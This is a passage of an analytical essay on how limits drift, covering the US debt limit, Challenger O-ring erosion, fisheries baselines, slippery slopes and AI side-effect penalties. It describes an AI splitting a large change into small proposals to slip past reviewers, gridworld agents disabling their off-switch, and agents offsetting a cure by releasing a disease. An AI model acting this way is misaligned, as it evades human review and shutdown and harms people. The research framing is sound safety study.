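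The range could also move faster than a rate limit would allow, because a level limit doesn't restrict how often people may revise it. How well a level limit holds therefore depends on the rule for changing it. Requiring a two-thirds vote or a five-year wait between revisions would make the limit harder to move, as long as people can't easily change that requirement too.

### The United States debt limit

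The US debt limit is a level limit with only an upper bound, set in law, on the number of dollars the Treasury may borrow. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Q&A* traces it to 1917, and the first limit on nearly all federal debt to 1939. The 1939 limit was $45 billion, about 10 per cent above the debt at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025), Congress has changed the limit 104 times since the end of the Second World War, or about once every nine months. The latest change, in July 2025, raised it by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion, more than 900 times the 1939 figure.

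That increase won't last long. The Cato Institute's *The Lame-Duck Choice* put the gross debt at $40.5 trillion in November 2026, when Republicans in Congress were discussing a further increase of up to $5 trillion. Politico expected the debt to hit the limit within weeks of the new Congress, according to Political Wire's *Bessent Faces a Debt Limit Reckoning with Democrats* (2026).

*Debt Limit Suspensions* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that Congress has suspended the debt limit eight times since 2013, and that after a suspension the limit automatically resets to cover whatever the Treasury borrowed in the meantime. When one suspension ended in January 2025, the limit was reset to $36.1 trillion, which was the level of the debt at that time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

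The timing of the decision helps explain why the debt limit keeps moving. By the time the debt approaches the limit, Congress has already passed the taxes and spending that make the borrowing necessary. Refusing to raise the limit would leave the government unable to pay bills it already owes, and the U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* page warns that a default would cause another financial crisis. Raising it does no comparable immediate harm. A floor on employment would have the same weakness if the legislature discussed it only after employers had replaced the workers.

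The debt limit still has some influence, because lawmakers can demand budget changes in return for raising it. In 2011 they paired an increase with spending caps. But Cato complains that Congress later moved away from those spending levels to avoid politically difficult choices, so the caps could be moved too.

### O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built from steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On 28 January 1986, a joint in the right booster failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original permitted range for erosion of the rings was therefore zero.

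The table shows the deepest erosion of a primary O-ring, in inches, on each earlier flight where inspectors found any. The figures come from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*. Field joints connect the booster's segments, and the nozzle joint connects the nozzle to the lowest segment. The last column describes what officials wrote or did in the reviews before later launches.

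| Flight | Launch | Field joint | Nozzle joint | Treatment in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 | none | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | none | 0.034 | Discussed at a lower level only |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 0.038 | none | "Acceptable risk" |
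| 51-D | Apr 1985 | none | 0.068 | No mention found |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | none | 0.171 | Presented as "closed" |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | none | 0.023 | No mention found |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | none | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | none | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | none | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

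The amount of damage that officials would accept increased, even though the erosion didn't get steadily deeper. In the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, the worst erosion before the accident was on the shuttle's second flight.

In March 1984 they justified accepting some erosion with a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and the test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal. The margin was 0.005 inches, or about 5.5 per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later described to the Commission a much wider margin, a factor of about two and a half, by comparing the deepest field-joint erosion, 0.053 inches, with a test in which a ring sealed despite losing 0.125.

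On flight 51-B, erosion then reached 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring behind it. NASA imposed a *launch constraint*, which was supposed to make officials resolve the problem, or explain why it wouldn't recur, before the next launch. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He and his colleagues blamed a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a bad seal, so they raised the pressure. But the stronger test blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Nozzle rings were damaged or leaked gas on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88 per cent at the highest.

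Judging erosion by whether it was "within experience base" meant that the standard could only loosen. The limit was the deepest erosion officials had accepted so far, so it rose whenever they accepted a deeper one. A re-centred range can move back if the variable does, but this limit could never fall. After 51-B it was 0.171 inches, so the 0.075 inches of erosion on 61-A looked ordinary, even though the primary seal on 51-B hadn't worked at all.

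The physicist Richard Feynman criticized a similar argument about margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either, so erosion meant something was wrong and nobody could say how bad it would be next time. Thiokol's model of erosion didn't help much, since the data behind its formula lay as far as a factor of two above and below the fitted curve.

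Feynman found that NASA had loosened its standard for the shuttle's main engines in the same way. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the running time NASA wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. Officials then argued that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure, so by their definition no engine had yet failed.

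The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process at NASA the *normalization of deviance*. She argued that people mostly followed the rules, and rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. In her account, engineers noticed a departure from the design, analysed it and formally accepted the risk, and their acceptance then became part of the standard for judging the next departure. If she is right, following procedure more carefully wouldn't have stopped the permitted range from widening, because it widened through that procedure.

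Some engineers objected. Leon Ray of NASA wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint design unchanged was unacceptable. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company that it could lose a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seal, but he told the Commission that he hadn't raised this with the right people.

Ratcheting explains only part of the accident, because the last step was large. Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F, while the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. Ring damage had occurred on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents had occurred in twenty warmer flights. A rule that kept each launch within 20°F of the previous one would have allowed every earlier flight and stopped this one.

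### Shifting baselines in fisheries

NASA officials moved the standard in meetings and left a record. Daniel Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes a standard that moves because one generation of experts replaces another. Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal.

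Suppose a fish stock falls by 20 per cent during each of four successive scientific careers. Each generation of scientists sees a moderate decline, but by the end only 41 per cent of the fish remain. If the newest scientists aimed to restore the stock to its size when they started work, they would bring it back to about half of its original size and count this as a full recovery. Some real laws have a similar defect, because they require fish populations to return to their level of about twenty years earlier, when people had already depleted them.

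Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes as evidence of what the sea used to contain. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished off Denmark in the 1920s and complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets. The one-page essay contains no measurements, but later surveys of fishers have found the effect.

For human-valued variables, the danger is that people lose track of the starting value, x₀. A legislature that has lowered an employment floor four times can look up the original figure if someone recorded it. If there is no record, or later officials consider the figure irrelevant, nobody measures how far the floor has moved in total.

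### Why people accept small changes

Legal scholars call ratcheting the slippery slope. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Eugene Volokh (2003) asked how one decision can lead to another, instead of treating every such claim as a fallacy. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. His standard example is gun registration leading to confiscation.

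One of his mechanisms is *small change tolerance*. People have limited time for politics and tend to spend it on changes that look important, so a small change may meet little opposition. Its supporters can then propose another, and the public never has to favour the total change.

Reputation makes this worse. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, part of the article's later serialization on Volokh's group blog, *The Volokh Conspiracy*, describes a neighbour who gives time and money to a campaign over a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Someone who cares little about the ban and doesn't expect it to lead to broader laws may think the neighbour is a bit of an extremist. So the people most worried about where a series of changes will end have a reason to keep quiet about each one.

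Courts can also change a rule in small steps. Legal rules are often vague at the edges, as *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out, so judges can extend a precedent slightly without seeming to change the law. The extended rule is vague at the edges too, so judges can extend it again.

Small change tolerance explains the Challenger case only partly, at best. NASA held long meetings about O-rings, so inattention wasn't the whole problem. Another of Volokh's mechanisms, the *attitude-altering* slope, fits better. On this kind of slope, people treat an earlier decision as evidence about what is right, as NASA officials did when they took each successful flight as evidence that the damage was safe. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another law article, makes the related point that slippery slopes in law and public policy work through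 arguments, because actions there usually need a justification. People who have accepted an argument for one step may find it awkward to reject the same argument for the next.

These mechanisms would also give an AI system a way around a level limit. If it knows that reviewers approve cuts of 3 points and resist larger ones, it could split a 12-point cut into four proposals without deceiving anyone about any one of them.

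### Forces that pull a variable back

One objection to the ratcheting argument is that changes in real variables often provoke reactions that slow further change. When fish become scarce, boats use more fuel for each catch, and some owners stop fishing. When employment falls, voters get angry and governments respond. A variable might therefore move only five steps in one direction even if the rule permits twenty.

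In a simple model, automation lowers employment by 1 percentage point a year, while political pressure raises it each year by a tenth of its distance below 60 per cent. The political effect grows as employment falls. At 50 per cent it also reaches 1 point a year, so employment stops falling even without a formal limit.

But this depends on people continuing to regard 60 per cent as normal. Suppose instead that their idea of normal also moves a tenth of the way towards the actual figure every year. Write g for the gap between the two, p for the yearly push, k for the strength of the pull and a for the speed at which people adjust. Each year the push widens the gap by p, while the pull and the adjustment narrow it by (k + a)g, so it settles at

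g = p / (k + a).

With p = 1 and k = a = 0.1, the gap settles at 5 points. The restoring force is then half a point a year, so employment keeps falling by the other half point every year. The force slows the decline but can't end it, because its target is falling too.

US debt shows that restoring forces can be strong and still not last. As a share of the economy, the debt subject to the limit fell from 118 per cent in 1946 to 32 per cent in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service. The debt in dollars generally rose over that period, but the economy grew faster. After 1981 the ratio rose, reaching 125 per cent by late 2025. The growth of the dollar limit therefore greatly overstates how much the debt grew relative to the economy. When economic growth stopped outpacing borrowing, the debt limit did not keep the ratio down.

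An organization can also build a restoring force on purpose. Feynman found no slippage in NASA's checks of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Yet managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they were expensive and the software had done well. Such a restoring force needs protection from the same ratchet, since every year without an accident makes it look less necessary.

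### When every step is an improvement

The other objection is that people may want a long series of steps. If medicine brings the death rate down from 8 per 1,000 to 4 in eight steps, nobody should complain that the total change was large. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, the conclusion of Volokh's series, opens with a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. She was wrong about the slope, but many people would say the town ended up better off. Volokh himself can see a slope and still favour the first step, as in Volokh (2005), which examines slippery-slope arguments about same-sex marriage and ends by explaining why he supports it.

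Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If U(x) is how good a state x is, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each step:

U(xₙ) − U(x₀) = [U(x₁) − U(x₀)] + … + [U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)].

If every bracket is positive, the total is positive, so steps that are all improvements by one fixed standard can't add up to a loss.

But people who approve steps one at a time often don't meet those conditions. They may ignore losses that are too small to notice. Suppose each of forty steps brings a visible gain of 0.5 and an unnoticed loss of 0.9. They will think they have gained 20 when they are 16 worse off. They may also misjudge the steps, as NASA did when it treated luck as evidence of safety.

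Or U may change along the way. Each generation of voters could judge correctly, by its own values, that a little less paid work is an improvement, while the people who set the original floor would have hated the result. The arithmetic doesn't determine which generation is right. Reviewers can at least compare each proposal with the original state as well as the current one, and ask whether they would approve the whole change if someone proposed it today. If they wouldn't, they should be able to say what they have learned since then that justifies the next step.

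## Both kinds of limit as penalties on an AI agent

Designers of AI agents also have to choose whether to measure change from an original state or a recent one. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*: they try actions, receive a numerical reward after each, and come to favour whatever brings the most reward. When the reward covers only the task, nothing discourages *side effects*, which are changes to the surroundings that the task didn't require. In the late 2010s, several researchers tried to prevent side effects by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and a *baseline*, the state used for comparison. The penalty resembles a level limit if the baseline is fixed, and a rate limit if the baseline moves with every action.

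### A price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d measures the distance between them, and β is a weight that the designer sets.

They preferred a penalty to a strict rule because some tasks need irreversible changes. A robot crossing a room can walk round a vase and lose only a little time, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

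There are three common baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began work. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose the share of adults in paid work starts at 60 per cent and would fall by 1 point a year without any AI system. An agent's actions add another point a year, so the share falls to 58, 56 and then 54 per cent. If d is the difference in percentage points, the agent's penalties before weighting are:

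| Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Inaction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the penalty measures how far the variable has moved in total, whatever the cause. With the inaction baseline, it measures only the total movement that the agent caused. Both penalties keep growing as employment moves further from the baseline, so they act as soft limits on its level. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty depends only on the change the agent added in the latest year, and it would still be 1 in the twenty-ninth year, when only 2 per cent of adults had a job.

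The inaction baseline comes from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which compares the actual world with one where nobody switched the AI on. The paper suggests describing the universe with a huge number of well-chosen variables and counting an action as low-impact if it barely changes their values. This is close to a level limit on a very long list of variables.

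In a recession, the stepwise baseline no longer works like a rate limit. If employment falls by 5 points in a year and the agent is responsible for half a point, the stepwise penalty is 0.5, although employment has fallen five times as fast as a rate limit of 1 point a year would allow. This is fair to the agent, and it removes any reason for the agent to prop up employment by force. But people have to cope with the whole 5 points. The response-time condition, r × τ < m, depends on how fast the variable itself moves, so capping one agent's contribution isn't enough to satisfy it.

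The other difference is that an agent will accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. With β = 1, an agent that can gain a reward of 50 by moving employment 10 points will do so, because the penalty is only 10. A hard cap below 10 points would prevent this. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that a penalty with a given weight leads to the same solution as some set of constraints. But which constraints those are depends on the rewards available, so the same β allows a bigger change when a task offers more reward.

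### Splitting a change into small steps

Suppose an agent moves a variable by 10 units in n equal steps, and the variable would otherwise stay where it is. If the agent pays a penalty equal to the size of each step, it pays 10/n a total of n times, so the total is 10 whatever n is. If it pays the square of each step, the total is

n × (10/n)² = 100/n.

| Number of steps | Size of each | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
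|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

A squared penalty is smaller when the agent moves the variable slowly and in even steps. Steps of 9 and 1 add up to a penalty of 82, while two steps of 5 add up to 50. With enough steps, the total penalty for moving the variable 10 units, or 1,000, can be close to zero. The linear penalty is no smaller when the agent goes slowly. These totals weight late penalties as heavily as early ones, but an agent that discounts the future has some reason to delay penalties under either formula.

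A hard cap of 1 unit per step forces the agent to take at least ten steps to move the variable 10 units, but it can take ten more afterwards and end up 20 units away. The squared penalty also slows the agent without limiting how far it goes. Suppose the agent's task gives a reward of 1 for each unit it moves the variable, and β is 1. A step of size δ then gives a net reward of δ − δ², which is highest when δ is 0.5. The agent moves half a unit at every step, and after 100 steps it has moved the variable 50 units. If the designer instead penalizes the squared distance from the *starting* state at every step, the agent does best to stay put until its last step and then move half a unit.

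In this example, the linear penalty limits neither speed nor distance when β is below 1, so the agent moves as far and as fast as it can. When β is above 1, the agent doesn't move at all. Taking small steps doesn't reduce the total penalty, because twenty steps of 2 points add up to the same penalty as one step of 40. Ratcheting works better on voters who barely notice small changes, since for them the penalty behaves more like the square of the change.

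Penalties on each step also don't cancel when the agent undoes a change. An agent that moves a variable 10 units and then moves it back accumulates a linear penalty of 20, although the variable has returned to its starting point. If the penalty instead measures distance from a fixed baseline at the starting point, it falls to zero once the variable is back, so the agent gains by undoing the change.

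### Interference

An agent with a starting-state baseline is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. If doctors lower the death rate from 8 per 1,000 to 7 without the agent's help, the agent is penalized for the difference, so it can raise its score by stopping the doctors. Researchers call this *interference*. The robot that has to keep cutting a growing tree to hold the tree's height constant has the same problem.

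Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In their Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so interfering doesn't help it with the task.

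Their distance measures track the agent's options, meaning the states it can still reach, rather than anything like a death rate. Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four possible states: both vases intact, only the first, only the second, or neither. An agent that hasn't broken anything can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, and if it breaks both, only one. *Relative reachability* averages the loss over all states, which gives a distance of 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two. A simpler measure, *unreachability*, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The distance is therefore 1 in either case, and an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the other.

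With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been irreversible and preventing that kept more states reachable. The penalty made the agent's behaviour worse, since an agent without any penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. The inaction and stepwise baselines removed the problem because the person eats the sushi anyway in both comparisons. Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state. It received the maximum penalty whatever it did, so the penalty had no influence on its behaviour.

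These results show the penalties at their best, with two advantages that a designer working in the real world would not have. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and chose the one that produced the best behaviour according to a score hidden from the agent. The agent's comparisons also relied on a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline gives the agent a different bad incentive, called *offsetting*, to cancel the good its task was meant to do. In the extreme example mentioned earlier, the system cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

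Suppose that without the agent, the death rate would stay at a baseline of 8 per 1,000 people for the next twenty years. The agent gains 5 for delivering a cancer cure that lowers the rate to 7, and loses 1 for each year in which the rate is 1 away from the baseline. If it delivers the cure and then does nothing, it scores 5 − 20 = −15. If it does nothing from the start, it scores 0. If it delivers the cure and a year later releases a new disease that kills as many people as cancer did, it is penalized only once and scores 5 − 1 = 4. Of the three, the agent scores highest by releasing the disease, which kills 10,000 people a year in a country of 10 million.

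Undoing an action can also do harm. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent with an inaction baseline should reverse its earlier actions as far as possible, regardless of the damage this causes.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The agent is penalized 1 point for delivering the cure, and from then on a death rate of 7 is the normal result of doing nothing. Leaving the cure in place gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4. Releasing the disease would add another 1-point penalty and lower the total to 3.

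Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of the stepwise baseline when they revised their paper, and compared it with the other baselines in an environment called Vase. A belt carries a vase towards an edge, where it will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. Agents with the inaction baseline often took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back, whereas agents with the stepwise baseline left it off.

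The way the designer measured distance also mattered. Some versions of relative reachability ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state and count only lost options. An agent with that measure left the vase off the belt even under the inaction baseline. It could always put the vase back, so taking it off hadn't removed any options and there was nothing to offset. But such a measure ignores every reversible change. An agent could cut employment from 60 per cent to 20 and incur no penalty, as long as it remained able to bring the jobs back.

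### Delayed effects

Removing the incentive to offset makes it harder to penalize delayed harm. Suppose the agent approves a building material that will start to poison people in ten years. On the day of the decision, the death rate is the same as it would have been without the approval, so a simple stepwise comparison shows no difference. In ten years, the deaths will happen whether or not the agent does anything that day, so they will be part of the baseline and the agent will never be penalized for them.

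The usual fix is to compare predicted futures. The agent simulates what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compares this with what would follow if it did nothing at all. Researchers call these simulations *inaction rollouts*. In the example, people die in one rollout and not in the other, so the agent is penalized when it approves the material. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time, which can miss harm that comes after that time. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all future steps, with less weight on distant ones.

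This fix applies the penalty earlier, while the agent can still choose differently. But it depends on a good prediction. If neither the agent nor anyone else knows that the material is poisonous, the two rollouts look the same.

### Five tests of attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measured distance by how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. For each of these *auxiliary* goals, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

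Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which the designer then scales and weights. They named the method *attainable utility preservation*. The reasoning is that a big accident, such as breaking expensive factory equipment, gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to specify. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals should therefore protect its ability to pursue the right one after a correction. The auxiliary goals don't even have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated thirty at random for most tests, and found that five were enough.

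They ran the method and several variants in five gridworlds. In each, the agent could cause one particular side effect:

| Agent | Wedges a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off-switch | Puts a rescued vase back on the belt | Stops a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
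| Inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Stepwise baseline, rollouts | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stepwise baseline, rollouts, losses only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Only the stepwise baseline with rollouts avoided all five. The starting-state baseline again led to interference and the inaction baseline to offsetting.

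The off-switch test shows why rollouts matter. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so comparing over one step gives a difference of only 1. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the real difference between staying on indefinitely and shutting down is 250. An agent without rollouts is therefore penalized far too little for resisting shutdown.

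The losses-only variant fails the same test for another reason. Escaping shutdown increases the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses doesn't apply to increases. A one-sided limit suits the death rate but not the agent's own abilities, because greater ability can make it harder for people to correct the agent. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that a two-sided penalty also discourages the agent from making desirable changes.

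Turner and colleagues also describe what each baseline assumes. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things suitably. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at the start are suitable. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes will keep adjusting to what the agent does, and a rate limit relies on the same assumption.

None of the experiments involved anything close to a social variable. Krakovna and colleagues call their environments simplistic, and computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of possible states. Turner and two co-authors extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments in 2020. But both methods measure what the agent can do or reach. A change in employment can matter enormously to people while hardly affecting the agent's abilities, so a penalty of this kind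 might allow it.

### When undoing a change is right

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. Lindner and colleagues retell an example from Krakovna's later work in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards. Closing the door doesn't cancel this penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, closing the door adds another penalty, because the vase would now break by default and the agent prevents that.

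An inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to release the disease after curing cancer. The formula treats the two cases alike because in each the agent has changed something and can change it back. They differ because saving lives was the purpose of the cure, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop.

Krakovna concluded that choosing a baseline involves a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes all offsetting, including the kind that would stop a delayed harm. The post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives a higher-stakes example. An agent has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running and leak radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. Under a stepwise baseline the leak is now the default, so adding the features counts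 as an impact. An agent that planned ahead could have built the safety features first, but not if it discovered the danger only after starting the reactor.

The same thing can happen with human-valued variables. If an agent pushes employment down to 45 per cent by mistake, a stepwise baseline starts from 45 the next year and gives the agent no reason to repair the damage. A rate limit has the same defect, because its formula doesn't contain x₀. If people can live well only within a narrow range of conditions, as with Ashby's essential variables, distance from last year's value is a poor substitute for distance from that range.

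Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer would reward the agent for every period in which the task stays accomplished. If the agent receives 2 for each year that the death rate stays at 7, and incurs a penalty of 1, it loses by cancelling the cure. It still gains by closing the door, because it receives no reward for leaving the door open.

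Lindner and colleagues give three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other harm from the finished task. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being shut down. They suggest using a causal model to work out which changes follow from reaching the goal, so that the agent leaves those alone and remains free to undo the rest. However, they could describe this approach only for tasks with a definite goal state.

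Krakovna has also suggested restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns its reward. The agent would then have no reason to undo a completed task, but would still have to undo its side effects during the next one. The restarted baseline is a range re-centred once per task. If each task lowers employment by a point, the baseline falls with it, and the agent is never penalized for the total decline.

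### When doing nothing is dangerous

Two of the three baselines treat doing nothing as harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

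An agent that dispatches a country's ambulances would have the same problem. If the death rate would be 9 without dispatching and is 8 with it, a penalty on distance from the inaction baseline punishes the agent for saving lives. A penalty on increases alone avoids this, but the agent could then let the death rate rise to 9 without being penalized. The baseline should be competent dispatching, which somebody would have to define. For tasks that need continuous control, Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline an open problem that has to be solved before anyone uses these penalties.

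Penalties also cause problems when small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Almost anything an agent does will eventually change the weather, and so change many details of the world. If all those differences count, every action carries a huge penalty and the agent does best by not acting. A designer can lower β until the agent acts, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it foresees more of the differences.

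Choosing the penalty weight β is difficult even without chaotic weather. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with β above 1 never walked to its goal, while one with a small β began to wedge the crate in the corner. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of values that are both useful and safe may be narrow, and that a designer who lowers β in fixed steps could skip it.

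Broad averages such as the death rate avoid some of this trouble, since most small disturbances cancel out across a whole population. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise recommended against describing the world in too much detail. They also argued for comparing probabilities instead of single histories. This would mean estimating how likely each death rate is if the agent acts and if it doesn't, then penalizing the difference between the two distributions. Random events that could happen either way would appear in both distributions. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that compared probabilities in this way.

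A broad measure can also combine things that people value very differently. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The penalty gives it a reason to choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen. No choice of baseline fixes this, because the problem is what the penalty measures.

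### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline much as Turner and colleagues did. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it and compares them with those of doing nothing. The paper rejects the starting-state baseline because it penalizes changes that the agent didn't cause. It uses the stepwise baseline rather than the inaction baseline because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and not at all for not acting. The same arguments were made in 2019, and they don't solve the problem of tasks in which not acting is dangerous.

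*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a level of performance as its baseline and considers whether an agent does better or worse than that level. In the work on side effects, the baseline is a state of the world from which the designer measures change. A penalty on change discourages a cure and a poisoning alike if they move the death rate by the same amount, whereas a comparison of performance can favour the cure. But comparing performance requires judging how good each outcome is, which penalties on change are meant to avoid.

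The paper also describes a related proposal that Kosoy made in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human. In that proposal, the reference is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. For the car on the highway, this would mean comparing the agent with a human driver instead of a car that nobody is steering.

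## Whether slow drift is noticed and stopped

A rate limit allows *drift*, which is change that is small in every period but large in total. The response-time condition therefore holds only if people detect the drift and are then able and willing to stop it. Reviewers can compare each new step with the original state, but only if somebody has noticed that the variable is moving. Psychologists, climate researchers and ecologists have studied detection, with mixed results. It is harder to study whether people could stop a drift they had detected, and most of that debate is still theoretical.

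### Pennies in a jar

The best-known experiment on noticing drift is in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), though one of the two authors no longer stands by it. The design is still useful because participants see the same change at two speeds.

In the first of four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. They had to approve or reject an estimate of the contents shown with each picture, and approving it meant signing a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the truth. For half the participants, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then judged identical estimates of about $14 until round 16. Participants who saw the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of these,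 compared with 24 per cent for those who saw the jump.

A rule that flagged any rise of more than 50 cents between rounds would have caught the jump but missed the gradual rise, because no step exceeded 47 cents. The 10 per cent rule, applied by someone who knew what the jar held, would have caught the gradual rise in round 4, when the estimate reached $11.21.

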